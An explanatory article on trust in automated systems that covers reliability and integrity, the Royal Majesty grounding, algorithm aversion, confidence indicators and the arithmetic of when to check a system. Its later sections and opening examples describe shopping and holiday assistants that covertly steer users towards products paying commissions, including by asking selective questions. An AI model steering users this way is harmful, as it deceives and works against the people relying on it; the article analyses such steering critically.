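# Trust in the reliability and in the integrity of automated systems

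## What it means to trust an automated system

Trust in automation is the attitude of people who rely on a machine or program for something that matters to them, even though they cannot fully check how it works. Engineers and psychologists have written about it since the 1970s. Much of the early work concerned plant controllers and autopilots, while more recent work concerns AI systems that advise their users and act for them.

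A car's automatic emergency brake is a simple case. Sensors scan the road ahead, and the system brakes if the car is about to hit something and the driver has not reacted. A driver may worry that it will miss a pedestrian in the dark or brake hard for a shadow on the motorway. Both are worries that the system will fail at its task, and it would be odd to worry that it serves someone else's interests.

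Someone who uses a shopping assistant, a chatbot that helps people choose what to buy, shares the driver's worry, since the assistant may misread a specification or recommend a model that no longer exists. If the assistant's operator collects a commission from the seller on each sale, the user also has reason to fear that the assistant will succeed in selling them whatever pays the highest commission. A more capable assistant reduces the first fear but may well increase the second.

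Much of this assistant already exists. In November 2026 OpenAI launched a feature that lets AI agents help users choose and buy products, at first for a limited number of American subscribers, according to Slashdot's *ChatGPT's New Wallet Lets AI Agents Shop For You* (2026). Merchants on the e-commerce platform Shopify can advertise directly inside ChatGPT in the United States, as Nichols (2026) reported in *Shopify becomes OpenAI's first e-commerce partner with ChatGPT Ads integration*. The example remains partly hypothetical because advertising is not a commission on sales, but the incentive behind it is real. *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026) notes that language models are costly to run and that advertising is an attractive way to pay for them. Where a company gains by steering buyers towards products with higher margins, the buyers' trust "becomes the channel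 through which influence operates".

A platform can steer users in this way without lying to them. *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel* (2026) tests one method on simulated shoppers, in which the platform changes only the questions that the assistant asks. Suppose that the paying seller's headphones have an unusually long battery life but are uncomfortable to wear. The assistant asks how much battery life matters and never brings up comfort. The user answers truthfully, and the program that makes the final recommendation follows those answers, but the user still ends up with the wrong headphones. Because the test involved no real buyers, it shows that the method can work but not how often anyone uses it.

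### Trust and vulnerability

The most widely used definition of trust comes from the study of organisations. *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust* (Mayer, Davis and Schoorman, 1995) defines it as one party's willingness to be "vulnerable to the actions of another party". This willingness rests on an expectation that the other party will do a particular thing that matters to the person who trusts, whether or not that person can watch or control them. *Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004) reviews the research on machines and defines trust similarly, as a person's attitude that an agent will help them reach their goals when the outcome is uncertain and they are vulnerable. The agent can be a person or an automated system.

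Both definitions depend on vulnerability, which means having something to lose. Mayer and colleagues show why this matters with examples of people who get along without trust. An employee may cooperate with a colleague only because a powerful manager would punish double-dealing. The employee risks very little and so has no need to trust. Predictability is not enough for trust either. A boss who always "shoots the messenger" is entirely predictable, and for that reason nobody brings the boss bad news. If trust were only a confident forecast, the staff would count as trusting this boss.

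A person trusts an automatic brake when they expect it to work and have something at stake if it fails. A driver in city traffic who expects the brake to stop the car trusts it, because the driver could hit a pedestrian if it fails. An engineer who watches a car drive at a foam dummy on a closed track may also be sure that it will stop, but has nothing at stake and so is not trusting the brake.

Mayer and colleagues hold that taking a risk is not enough for trust. A farmer who plants a crop takes a chance on the rain, but they deny that the farmer trusts the weather, because there is no identifiable other party in the relationship. They reserve trust for parties whom the truster perceives as acting with volition. Lee and See set no such condition. The difference matters for machines because some philosophers hold that people can only rely on a machine, not trust it in the strict sense.

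### From belief to behaviour

Mayer and colleagues call trust a willingness, while Lee and See call it an attitude. Other researchers have used the word for a belief or for the trusting act itself. To organise these definitions, Lee and See borrowed a framework from the social psychologists Icek Ajzen and Martin Fishbein. In this framework, people form beliefs from experience and from what they hear. Those beliefs give rise to an attitude, which is partly a matter of feeling. The attitude inclines a person towards an intention, which leads to behaviour if circumstances allow.

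For instance, a driver reads that an emergency brake did well in tests (a belief), feels at ease with it (an attitude), decides to leave it on in town (an intention) and then drives with it on, perhaps watching the car in front a little less closely (behaviour). Trust is the attitude in this sequence, and reliance is the behaviour of acting on a system's output or leaving a task to it. Other things also affect reliance, such as the person's workload, their confidence in their own skill, and the effort of switching the system on.

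People can trust an automated system without using it. Lee and See give the example of operators who trust an automatic controller and intend to use it but do not have time to engage it. Someone who observed only their behaviour would wrongly conclude that they distrust the controller.

*Psychological and Organizational Implications of Computer-Mediated Work* (Zuboff, 1981), which draws on field research in several large organisations, describes a case of reliance without trust. A data analyst at a large bank had to take most of her information from a central computer system in which she had "little or no trust". Her data sometimes came back mutilated or disappeared, and even when the system ran smoothly she doubted that it was doing the right calculations. She kept parallel records and reworked most of the figures by hand, so a report took almost twice as long as it should have. She relied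 on the system for data but not for calculations. Such partial reliance is common, and Lee and See warn that reliance is often a matter of degree and that treating it as all or nothing is a simplification.

Measured trust can depend on whether researchers ask people about it or observe their behaviour. *Principles for understanding trust in artificial intelligence* (Everett, Claessens and colleagues, 2026) cites a cross-cultural study in which people reported less trust in AI moral advisers than in human ones, but changed their judgements to a similar extent after advice from either.

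### Actual and perceived trustworthiness

Whether trust in an automated system is correct depends on the system's trustworthiness, meaning the qualities it actually has that bear on whether to trust it. Perceived trustworthiness is what people believe about those qualities. Everett and colleagues insist on distinguishing the two because a system can have either one without the other. They argue that engineers can build a safe and reliable system but cannot program people to trust it, because people form their impressions from limited and sometimes irrelevant cues. For example, many designers use explanations to make AI systems more open to inspection, partly in the hope of earning trust, but the evidence on whether this raises trust is mixed.

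The distinction is easy to lose because much of the psychological literature uses "trustworthiness" to mean only perceived trustworthiness. In the model of Mayer and colleagues, trust comes from the ability, benevolence and integrity that the truster perceives in the other party, rightly or wrongly.

A system's trustworthiness also depends on more than its capability. In a diagram of calibration, meaning how well trust matches the system being trusted, Lee and See label one axis "automation capability" and add "trustworthiness" in brackets, as if the two were the same. They nearly are for the emergency brake, since a brake that reliably detects pedestrians and stops in time deserves the driver's trust. The shopping assistant's capability tells the user much less, because the user needs to know which product it recommends when the best one is not the best-paying one. Lee and See partly acknowledge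 this elsewhere in the review, where they count a system's purpose among the grounds for trusting it.

### Misuse and disuse

When trust and trustworthiness do not match, people tend to rely on a system too much or too little. The usual names for these errors, misuse and disuse, come from Parasuraman and Riley (1997). Misuse is overreliance on automation, with no implication of malice, and it can bias people's decisions or lead them to stop monitoring the system properly. Disuse is neglecting or underusing automation, often because of false alarms. For example, a driver whose automatic brake has engaged three times for no reason may switch it off permanently. Parasuraman and Riley also describe abuse, in which designers and managers automate a job without due regard for the effects on the people who remain in it.

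Lee and See illustrate misuse with the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, which ran aground near Nantucket Island on 10 June 1995 while sailing from Bermuda to Boston with 1,509 people on board. The US National Transportation Safety Board's *Grounding of the Panamanian Passenger Ship Royal Majesty* (1997) traces the accident to the antenna cable of the satellite navigation (GPS) receiver, which came loose about 52 minutes after departure. The receiver switched to dead reckoning, estimating the ship's position from its speed and heading without accounting for wind or current. The only signs of the change were a one-second chirp and a few small letters on a screen away from the main console. The autopilot kept steering by these estimates because its makers had not programmed it to check whether the receiver had marked its data as invalid.

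The ship drifted about 17 miles off course, and by the NTSB's count the crew failed to notice for more than 34 hours (Lee and See give 24). The officers plotted the ship's position by hand every hour, but they took the coordinates from the same receiver. A second radio navigation system was working and would have exposed the error if they had compared the two systematically. On the last evening the lookouts reported red lights where there should have been none, and later blue and white water dead ahead. The second officer acknowledged these reports but did nothing. He told the captain he had seen a buoy when he had not, because he had "checked the GPS and was on track". Nobody died, and the damage and lost revenue came to about $7 million.

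The NTSB listed the officers' "overreliance on the automated features" of the bridge first among the probable causes, along with poor training, poor design and the second officer's failure to act. Their trust was understandable, because the GPS had served the ship well for three and a half years before the one voyage when its cable was loose. The NTSB suggests that this record may have convinced the officers that they no longer needed a second source. Nobody had measured the officers' trust, so this is an inference from testimony, but a plausible one.

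Lee and See illustrate disuse with paper mills that Zuboff studied, where some operators rejected the new automated controllers and so lost part of their benefit. These operators had learned over years to judge the pulp by direct contact and now had to judge it from a screen. *I wouldn't bank on IT*, a review of Zuboff's later book on the subject, describes a "crisis of trust" in which workers wondered what the symbols meant and what pressing a button did. Misuse occurred in the same setting. The Christian Science Monitor's *Computer transformations in the world of workers* recounts that some workers came to depend so completely on the computer that they could not recognise a problem on the floor unless it showed up on their screens.

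People may also leave a system unused for reasons other than distrust, however. Zuboff also describes a bank that installed a system to do routine credit calculations for its analysts. Six months later, none of the twenty analysts had used it. They complained that it intruded on the part of the job they valued, and one asked, "Why should I let it do my thinking for me?" An analyst could make this objection even if the system's calculations were always right.

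### From people to machines

Researchers first studied trust between people. The psychologist Morton Deutsch wrote on trust and suspicion in the late 1950s, Julian Rotter treated trust as a lasting personality trait in the 1960s, and others studied trust in couples and then in workplaces. In 1975 the engineer Thomas Sheridan suggested that trust might govern dealings between people and automation much as it does between people. Experimenters took up the idea in the following decades, often using simulated plants in which volunteers could run a pump themselves or leave it to an automatic controller. Lee and See concluded from this work that people tend to rely on automation they trust and reject automation they do not. They also urged caution in applying findings about people to machines, because automation has no intentions of its own, although it embodies those of its designers, and does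 not behave well to earn people's good opinion, as a colleague might.

In 1983 the sociologist Bernard Barber distinguished trust that people will perform their role competently from trust that they will honour a duty to put someone else's interests before their own, as a trustee or a doctor should. This distinction carried over less completely from the older research. The duty was not at issue with the *Royal Majesty* or the paper mills, because nobody stood to gain from a wrong position or a spoiled batch of pulp. Everett and colleagues think that a focus on performance may have made sense while automated systems had narrow functions, but that it is no longer enough for AI systems that take part in social life.

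Applied to machines, Barber's distinction is between trust in reliability and trust in integrity. The first, which some studies call performance trust or competence trust, is trust that a system can do its task and does it consistently. The second, also known as moral trust or alignment trust, is trust that a system keeps to acceptable principles and does not act against the user's interests.

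## Trust in reliability

People trust a system's reliability because of its performance, which Lee and See describe as what the system does now and has done in the past. Performance covers ability, reliability and predictability. Ability is what the system can do, and reliability is how consistently it does it. *Individual Differences in Attributes of Trust in Automation* (Sheridan, 2019) defines reliability statistically, as a lack of error. Predictability is how well a person can foresee what the system will do, including when it will fail.

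An automatic emergency brake can lack ability, reliability or predictability. If its cameras don't work in the dark, it lacks the ability to detect pedestrians at night, however well it works by day. If it can detect them at night but misses one in ten, it has the ability but is unreliable. If the pedestrians it misses are those in dark clothing, a driver who knows this can watch for them. If the driver sees no pattern in the misses, the brake is also unpredictable, and the driver has to watch for everyone.

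For some systems, almost nothing matters except reliability. Sheridan gives the example of the mechanism that shuts down a nuclear reactor by dropping control rods into it when certain conditions arise. It has to work instantly and without an operator, so its reliability is critical and how pleasant it is to deal with is irrelevant. He contrasts this with a coffee maker that works perfectly but whose owner returns it because they find it gaudy.

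### Calibration, resolution and specificity

Lee and See use three terms to describe how well a person's trust fits a system. The first, calibration, is the overall match between trust and the system's capability. A driver who expects the automatic brake to stop for 99 hazards in 100, when it stops for 90, overtrusts it, so the driver's trust is poorly calibrated.

Researchers have defined calibration in different ways. *A Systematic Review on Fostering Appropriate Trust in Human-AI Interaction* (Mehrotra, Degachi and colleagues, 2023) describes a 1994 study that defined it as the relation between a system's reliability and how much people rely on it, rather than how much they trust it. In that study, information about an expert system helped users judge its reliability but had little effect on their willingness to take its advice.

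Resolution is how finely trust distinguishes between levels of capability. Suppose a driver owns two cars, one with a brake that catches 99 hazards in 100 and one with a brake that catches 70. The driver expects the good brake to catch 86 and the bad one to catch 83. These expectations are right on average, but the driver undertrusts the good brake and overtrusts the bad one.

Specificity is how closely trust is tied to a particular part of a system and a particular moment. A driver's trust has low functional specificity if they switch off a working emergency brake because the car's lane-keeping system drifts. Trust with low temporal specificity reflects only a system's long-run record, not changes in its current state. The officers of the *Royal Majesty*, for instance, kept trusting their GPS after its cable had come loose.

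Telling people to be more wary improves neither resolution nor specificity. In *Trust, distrust, and appropriate reliance in (X)AI*, a survey of research on trust in AI and in methods for explaining it, Visser, Peters and colleagues (2023) point out that lower trust would reduce overtrust but would also reduce all reliance, including where it is correct. They argue that people need to be able to identify reasons not to rely on a system in a given case. Some evidence suggests that trusting people do not lack this ability. Lee and See report an experiment in which people who scored high on a scale of complacency towards automation detected 53.4% of the automation's failures, compared with 18.7% for people who scored low. The result surprised researchers, and Lee and See tentatively suggest that trusting people may be better at adjusting their trust to what a system can do.

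### When to rely without checking

How reliable a system has to be depends on how much harm its errors do and how much effort it takes to catch them. Suppose a small firm uses an AI system to copy figures from scanned invoices. A clerk can compare each figure with the original, which costs $2 of working time and catches every error. If nobody checks, a wrong figure on an invoice for office supplies costs the firm $20 to correct later.

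Call the cost of checking c, the cost of an uncaught error L, and the system's error rate p. Checking costs c every time. Relying without checking costs nothing when the system is right and L when it is wrong, which comes to an average of p × L. Relying is therefore cheaper when p × L is less than c, or in other words when

p < c / L.

For office supplies, c / L is 2 / 20, or 0.1. If the system is right more than 90% of the time, the firm should rely on it without checking. Suppose the same system also copies the account number for a property purchase, where a wrong digit would send $200,000 to a stranger. Checking still costs $2, but c / L falls to 0.00001, so the system has to be right more than 99.999% of the time. A system that is right 99% of the time is reliable enough for the office supplies, but its error rate is a thousand times too high for the property purchase.

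The formula assumes that all errors are equally costly, that the firm knows the error rate and cares only about average cost, and that checking catches every error. If a single loss of $200,000 would bankrupt a firm, it has reason to check even when the error rate is somewhat below the threshold. If the clerk catches only a fraction d of the errors, checking is worth less, and the threshold rises to c / (d × L). With a clerk who catches half of them, the firm should stop checking supplies invoices once the error rate falls below 20%. The threshold rises only because each $2 check is less likely to catch an error, not because the system is any safer to rely on.

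The error rate may also vary from case to case, and then specificity saves money. Suppose one scan in ten is smudged, and the system misreads 30% of the smudged scans but only 1% of the clean ones. Its overall error rate is 3.9%, well below the 10% threshold, so a firm that knows only this figure will check nothing and lose an average of 78 cents per invoice. A firm that checks only the smudged scans spends an average of 20 cents per invoice on checking and loses 18 cents to errors on the clean ones, for a total of 38 cents, about half as much with the same system.

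### How many trials a low error rate requires

The firm can estimate the error rate by checking the system's work for a while. If it finds no errors, the rate is probably low, but a short run without errors is weak evidence. A system that errs one time in a hundred will process 30 invoices without an error about three times in four.

By a rule of thumb known as the rule of three, if a system completes n independent trials without a failure and n is large, one can state with 95% confidence that its true error rate is below about 3 / n. If the true error rate is p, the chance of n trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest rate still reasonably compatible with such a record is found by setting this chance equal to 5% and solving for p. For large n the answer is close to 3 / n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. The 95% confidence describes the method, in the sense that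 if the true rate were 3 / n or higher, a failure-free run of this length would happen at most about one time in twenty.

For the office supplies, the firm needs to show that the error rate is below 0.1, which takes about 30 trials without an error. For the property purchase, it needs to show that the rate is below 0.00001, which takes about 300,000 trials without an error. At a hundred such payments a day, that would take more than eight years. If a single error occurs, the bound rises from about 3 / n to about 4.7 / n, and the firm needs about 470,000 trials.

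To gather this evidence, the firm needs about 3 × L / c trials, and checking each one costs c, so the whole test costs about 3 × L, as much as three errors. That is $60 for the office supplies and $600,000 for the property purchase. When errors are expensive, a single user can rarely justify the test and has to depend on evidence that others have gathered.

The rule of three applies only if the trials resemble later use, the system stays the same, and someone notices every failure. It also assumes that errors are accidents, which may not hold if the system's maker has a conflict of interest. The easiest condition to overlook is that the trials must be independent. The *Royal Majesty*'s receiver gave good positions for three and a half years, but all of them came through the same intact cable, so they showed little about how the bridge would cope when the cable came loose. Sheridan's reactor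 shutdown, by contrast, operates so rarely that ordinary use provides hardly any trials.

### Why people ignore a good alarm

An overall error rate can also mislead when the event a system looks for is rare. Suppose the firm adds a program that flags fraudulent invoices, and one invoice in 1,000 is fraudulent. The program flags 99% of the fraudulent invoices and wrongly flags 1% of the legitimate ones, so it classifies 99% of invoices correctly.

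Out of 100,000 invoices, 100 are fraudulent, and the program flags 99 of them. It also flags 999 of the 99,900 honest invoices. The clerk therefore receives 1,098 alarms, of which 99, or about 9%, are true. Although the program flags only 1% of honest invoices, false alarms outnumber true ones by about ten to one because there are 999 honest invoices for every fraudulent one.

To the clerk, the program seems nearly always wrong. The chance that the first ten alarms are all false is about 39%. A clerk who investigates ten flagged invoices and finds nothing may reasonably conclude that the program does not work, and may put off investigating the eleventh. Lee and See report that people respond more slowly to warnings once false alarms occur. But in the experiment they cite, people who heard that the false-alarm rate was lower than it really was did not slow down in the same way.

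Whether the clerk is wrong to ignore the alarms depends on how much a missed fraud costs compared with an investigation. If investigating a flagged invoice costs $2 and the typical fraud costs $20, the average loss from ignoring an alarm is 9% of $20, or $1.80, so ignoring it is slightly cheaper. If the typical fraud costs $200,000, the average loss is about $18,000, and the clerk should investigate every alarm even though ten out of eleven will be false. The clerk's experience of the alarms is the same in both cases, so it is a poor guide to whether to investigate them.

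The clerk can also trust the program far more when it does not flag an invoice than when it does. Only about one in 99,000 unflagged invoices is fraudulent. A clerk who trusts the program equally in both cases will trust it too much when it flags an invoice or too little when it doesn't.

Even if the program caught every fraudulent invoice, only about 9% of its alarms would still be true. Cutting the rate of false alarms from 1% to 0.1% would raise that share to about half. A designer who makes a detector more sensitive so that it misses nothing usually adds false alarms. The clerk may then stop checking the alarms and catch less fraud, even though the program flags more of it.

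### Trust and self-confidence in a simulated plant

Operators of industrial plants often have to choose instead whether to leave a task to the automation or do it by hand. If the two take equal effort, the operator should use whichever makes fewer errors, so the decision depends on the operator's own reliability as well as the machine's.

Lee and Moray studied this choice in a simulated pasteurisation plant, in experiments published in 1992 and 1994. The plant was a microworld, a version of a real system that keeps its essential elements but is simple enough for a controlled experiment. Operators could run it by hand or use automatic controllers, and the experimenters introduced faults and tracked how trust changed.

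In the 1992 experiment, trust fell after a fault and recovered as the plant ran without faults. Lee and Moray used regression to identify what caused the changes. They then used time series analysis, which relates each measurement to earlier ones, to describe how trust changes over time in response to events. They called the result a trust transfer function.

Lee and Moray proposed that operators choose between manual and automatic control based on both their trust in the controllers and their self-confidence, meaning their confidence that they could control the plant themselves. As Visser and colleagues summarise the 1994 results, operators did not use the automation when they trusted it less than they trusted themselves. An operator may therefore leave a good controller unused because they overrate their own skill, even if they judge the controller correctly. According to Lee and See, some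 people's trust also changed substantially as the automation's capability changed, while other people's changed relatively little.

Lee and See describe a later experiment with a similar plant that tested whether this pattern is specific to machines. Participants could delegate control of a pump either to an automatic controller or to what they thought was another operator but was in fact the same controller. Trust was more closely related to the decision to delegate when participants believed they were dealing with a machine. When they believed they were dealing with a person, the decision also depended on how trustworthy they thought they appeared to others.

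### Algorithm aversion

In the plant, trust recovered after a fault, but the best-known experiments on how people react when they see a system err suggest that they may stop using it before their trust can recover. In *Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) asked people to bet on either a human forecaster or a statistical model, a formula built from past data. They proposed that people lose confidence in an algorithm more quickly than in a person who makes the same mistake.

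In their first study, 361 participants acted as business school admissions officers. They forecast how real past students had ranked among their classmates, using information such as test scores and interview quality. The researchers randomly divided the participants into four groups. One group made 15 practice forecasts and saw how accurate they were, another saw the model's forecasts and how accurate those were, a third did both, and a control group skipped this stage. All participants then chose whether to be paid based on their own forecasts or the model's for ten more students, at $1 for each forecast within five percentiles of the student's actual rank.

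The model predicted more accurately than the participants, but still poorly. In the paid round it was off by 22 percentiles on average, against 27 for the participants, and would have earned them $1.78 instead of $1.38. Yet participants who had seen the model's results were significantly less likely to bet on it than those who had not, even if they had watched it outperform them.

Dietvorst and colleagues found the same effect with a different task, in which participants ranked American states by their number of departing airline passengers. The model's advantage was much larger in this task, with people making 90–97% more error than it did. In a study with 410 participants, seeing the model perform made people less willing to use it, but the difference was not statistically significant among those who had seen it beat them. The researchers repeated the study with 1,036 participants, partly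 because they had seen weaker results in similar earlier studies, and this time the difference was significant in that group too. The effect also held in a further study, where 354 participants chose between the model's forecasts and another person's, so it is not only a matter of pride in one's own judgement.

The confidence ratings help explain the choices. On a scale from 1 to 5, confidence in the model in the first study was 3.04 in the control group and 2.49 among those who had seen only the model's results. Participants who saw their own results did not lose confidence in themselves significantly, although their errors were larger. It was sensible to lose confidence in a model that missed by 22 percentiles, but participants were mistaken not to lose confidence in the human forecaster as well, who was worse.

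Self-confidence mattered here as it did in the pasteurisation plant. In a study of 206 people who saw both sets of forecasts, some were paid for any forecast within 20 percentiles of the truth, an easier target than five. These participants were less likely to choose the model than those with other payment rules. They were more confident in themselves than the others were, and no less confident in the model.

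Readers have often taken these experiments to show that people dislike algorithms in general. Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, object that the 2015 paper is about the effect of seeing an algorithm err, not about how often people use algorithms. They argue that people prefer algorithmic to human judgement. The two findings are compatible. Even in the 2015 data, participants who had not seen the model perform were more confident in it than in the human forecaster.

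Later work has also found conditions that weaken the aversion. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2018), in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, report that people will use an imperfect algorithm if they can modify it, even slightly. Reich, Kaju and Maglio (2022) concluded from seven preregistered studies that people avoid algorithms that err because they assume that algorithms cannot learn from mistakes. They describe this assumption as often faulty, and pointing out that an algorithm can learn is one way to reduce the aversion. When the assumption is true, it is a fair reason for caution, because a fault that nobody corrects will recur.

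Custom may account for part of the effect too. Tariq, Fugelsang and Koehler (2025), in *Using conventional framing to offset bias against algorithmic errors*, gave 594 people a scenario in which either an admissions officer or an algorithm failed to spot 16 out of 30 students who would not graduate. Some participants read that colleges normally used human officers, and others that they normally used algorithms. On a scale from 1 to 6 that combined the seriousness of the mistake with concern about the method, the algorithm scored 5.01 and the officer 4.23 when human officers were the norm. When algorithms were the norm, the scores were 4.91 and 4.60, so the gap shrank by more than half. Across this and a second study, with 1,199 participants in total, the bias sometimes disappeared. The cases were invented and nobody had money at stake, but the results suggest that algorithm aversion may fade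 where people come to see algorithms as normal.

### Signs of confidence and sources

Chatbot users seldom have a table of the system's past errors, so they have to judge each answer as it comes. Developers can help by adding indicators, such as a statement of the system's confidence or a list of sources. In *When Should I Trust This?*, Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026) tested such indicators in an experiment with 5,151 American adults who used AI at least monthly.

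Each participant saw one screenshot of a chatbot answering a question about caring for a houseplant, a physics calculation or the dose of a blood-pressure drug. The answer was either right or wrong. The wrong drug answer, for instance, gave a starting dose of 500 mg instead of 100 mg. Some participants saw no indicator. Others saw a label or a speech bubble that marked confidence as high or low, a percentage (85% or 30%), icons for sources, or source icons together with cautious or confident wording. Participants rated their trust from 1 to 5, learned whether the answer was right, and rated their trust again.

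The indicators made a small difference before participants learned the truth. Participants trusted the chatbot somewhat more with a confidence label or source icons than with a percentage. They rated answers marked with high confidence slightly more accurate than those marked with low confidence, at 3.77 against 3.62 out of 5. They also rated right answers only slightly more accurate than wrong ones, at 3.78 against 3.63, which is poor resolution in Lee and See's terms.

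After participants learned whether the answer was right, the type of indicator no longer had a significant effect on trust, while the correctness of the answer had a very large one. Among participants who had seen a confidence indicator, trust rose by an average of 0.45 points if the answer was right and fell by 1.42 if it was wrong. Warren and colleagues connect the steep fall to algorithm aversion. They also found that high confidence in a wrong answer led to an especially large loss of trust, so they suggest that cautious indicators may be preferable.

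The disappearance of the effect is not strong evidence against indicators, because they are meant to help people who do not yet know whether an answer is right. The small effect before participants knew is stronger evidence, but the design may have contributed to it. Participants judged a single static screenshot and had no decision to make, so they had little reason to study the indicator. High and low confidence also appeared with both right and wrong answers, so the experiment shows how people react to displayed confidence, but it cannot show whether an accurate indicator would improve their calibration.

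Even an accurate indicator can lower trust in good answers along with bad ones. Warren and colleagues cite an earlier study in which highlighting the uncertain parts of a model's output reduced overreliance but also made people reject more correct answers. People also disagree about what a confidence percentage means. Of the eight users Warren and colleagues interviewed, some took it to be the chance that the answer was right, while others took it to be the share of the answer that was accurate or that came from the cited source. One user thought that high confidence meant the system had already checked the answer, "So I wouldn't need to do that". Yet if 85% confidence means that an answer has a 15% chance of being wrong, then by the invoice firm's figures the answer is worth checking even when a mistake costs only $20.

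## Trust in integrity and how it differs

When an invoice system misreads a smudged digit, neither the system nor the company that made it gains anything. The calculations so far assumed errors of this kind. If somebody gains from an error, the user also needs to know whose interests the system serves, and an error rate is a poor guide to that.

### Ability, integrity and benevolence

In the model of Mayer and colleagues, ability is the set of skills that lets a party get things done in a particular area. Integrity is the degree to which the party keeps to principles the truster finds acceptable. Benevolence is good intent towards the truster or, as Lee and See put it, the extent to which the party's motives align with the truster's.

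A tax adviser with ability knows the tax code, one with integrity refuses to falsify a return, and a benevolent one looks for a deduction the client has overlooked, even though nobody would notice if they didn't. Someone can have any of these qualities without the others. For example, an adviser who invents deductions for a friend is benevolent but lacks integrity. A tax inspector who applies the same rules to everyone has integrity but no special goodwill towards any taxpayer.

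Integrity requires more than following principles consistently, because the truster must also find those principles acceptable. An adviser who overcharges every client who seems confused is following a principle, but no client would accept it.

Trust in integrity, in the broad sense, also covers benevolence. The shopping assistant will usually have both or lack both. If it secretly favours a paying seller, for example, it is dishonest and works against its user. But if it posts false complaints about a hotel to get its user a refund, it acts for the user while breaking a principle that most people hold.

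### Performance, process and purpose

Lee and See describe the grounds for trusting a machine in different terms, taken from Lee and Moray's 1992 work. Performance is what the automation does. Process is how it works, and in particular whether its algorithms suit the situation and can achieve the operator's goals. Purpose is why its designers built it, and whether people are using it as the designers intended. Lee and See match performance with ability, process with integrity and purpose with benevolence.

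They sort many older accounts of trust under the same headings. One is Barber's, which includes competence, the duty to put another's interests first, and a general expectation that the natural and moral order will persist. Another comes from John Rempel, John Holmes and Mark Zanna, psychologists who studied couples in 1985 and held that trust in a partner rests on predictability, then on dependability, and finally on faith that the partner will go on caring whatever happens.

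| Account | Performance | Process | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mayer and colleagues | Ability | Integrity | Benevolence |
| Barber | Competence | Persistence | Duty to put another's interests first |
| Rempel and colleagues | Predictability | Dependability | Faith |
| Zuboff | Trial and error | Understanding | Leap of faith |

Ability matches performance closely, since both concern how well the party does the task, but integrity matches process more loosely. Principles do resemble an algorithm in that they shape what a person does in many situations, as an algorithm does for a machine. But Lee and See expect operators to trust an algorithm that they can understand and that seems able to achieve their goals, and an algorithm can be easy to understand without being principled. For example, a program that lists products by commission, highest first, is simple and follows its rule without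 exception, but few buyers would find that rule acceptable. Conversely, a neural network might pick the best product for every buyer even though nobody can understand how.

The commission rule does fail Lee and See's other condition, because it does not achieve the buyer's goals, but a program that lists products by colour fails it too. The condition therefore does not distinguish useless algorithms from those that serve somebody else.

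Benevolence and purpose match only if the designers want what the user wants. They nearly always match in a milk plant, because the designer, the owner and the operator all want safe milk. But if a company builds a shopping assistant to sell more high-margin goods, the assistant fulfils its purpose each time it steers a buyer towards them, whether or not that serves the buyer. *Trust Violations due to Error or Choice* (Kox, Hennekens and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of security robots that patrol car parks to prevent break-ins. People may distrust these robots because they intrude on privacy, and the paper attributes this distrust to the robots' purpose, meaning what they were designed to do, rather than to their performance.

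Lee and See partly allow for this, since they count shared values and the absence of a motive to lie under purpose. Purpose therefore covers both what the designers built the system to do and whether that is good for the user. They advise giving users information about performance, process and purpose so that users' trust becomes more appropriate. Because purpose covers both, the operator of a shopping assistant could publish its accuracy, outline its ranking method and state that its purpose is to help people shop, all without mentioning the commission.

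Such an omission can have wide effects because, as Lee and See point out, people infer one basis for trust from another. A buyer who believes the assistant exists to help them will tend to assume its ranking is fair. If they are wrong about its purpose, they are likely to be wrong about its process too.

### Trust in the assistant and trust in its developer

The more recent *Should Users Trust Advanced AI Assistants?* (Manzini, Keeling and colleagues, 2024) avoids some of these difficulties by referring directly to the user's interests. It distinguishes competence trust, the belief that a party has the skills to do what it is supposed to do, from alignment trust, the belief that the party is appropriately aligned with the user's values and interests. Alignment trust covers both integrity and benevolence in Mayer and colleagues' sense. Manzini and colleagues work at Google, which makes such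 assistants.

Users can place either kind of trust in the assistant or in its developer. A buyer may believe that a shopping assistant can compare headphones accurately (competence trust in the assistant) and that it ranks them by how well they suit the buyer (alignment trust in the assistant). The buyer may also believe that the company behind it knows how to build and test such a product (competence trust in the developer) and that the company wants buyers to get the right headphones (alignment trust in the developer).

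These beliefs depend on one another. Manzini and colleagues argue that an assistant can be trustworthy only if its developer has the competence to make it capable, and both the competence and the motives to align it with its users. Their example is a medical assistant trained on posts from an internet forum where non-experts discuss their ailments. Its advice may sound convincing but be unsafe, even though its developer wanted it to be safe.

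Their other example is an assistant that books holidays. The user thinks of it as a trusted friend who knows their tastes, but its developer has designed it to favour airlines and hotels that pay for access to the user. In both examples the user gets bad advice from an assistant that seemed to be on their side. The developer of the medical assistant has every reason to correct it once someone points out the problem, whereas the developer of the holiday assistant would lose money by doing so.

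A system may also have more than one developer. Manzini and colleagues note that one company often builds the underlying model and another turns it into a product. The shop that wrote a shopping assistant's instructions has an interest in which headphones people buy, but the company that trained the model may have none.

Users seldom know what an assistant optimises for when they judge its alignment. Manzini and colleagues warn that users may instead rely on its friendly manner or apparent role. For instance, a user may expect a medical assistant to be committed to their health because doctors have professional duties, although the assistant has no such duty.

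### How a commission can hide in a good record

If a shopping assistant's recommendations have been good on average, a user might hope to avoid these questions and look only at the results. A numerical example shows when the reasons behind those results don't matter.

Suppose two pairs of headphones have the same price. Pair A is worth $100 to the buyer and pair B is worth $80. The seller of B pays the assistant's operator a commission of $15, and the seller of A pays nothing. The assistant scores each product by giving a weight of w to its value for the buyer and 1 − w to the commission. The weight w can range from 0, where only the commission counts, to 1, where only the buyer's interests count.

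Pair A scores 100w, and pair B scores 80w + 15(1 − w). The assistant recommends B when

80w + 15(1 − w) > 100w,

which simplifies to 15 > 35w, or w < 3/7. An assistant that gives the buyer's interests less than about 43% of the weight will therefore recommend the worse headphones.

More generally, if one product pays a commission of c and is worth d less to the buyer than the other, the assistant recommends it when w < c / (c + d). An assistant with a weight of 0.5 recommends A in this example, so it looks honest. If the seller of B raises the commission to $25, the threshold rises to 25 / 45, or about 0.56, and the same assistant recommends B. A record of good advice at low commissions therefore does not guarantee that an assistant will advise buyers well when commissions rise.

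Even an assistant that gives the buyer's interests a weight of 0.9 is not quite honest. If a product pays a $15 commission, the assistant recommends it whenever the buyer would lose less than about $1.67 by choosing it. Few buyers would notice such a small loss, although it could add up over many purchases.

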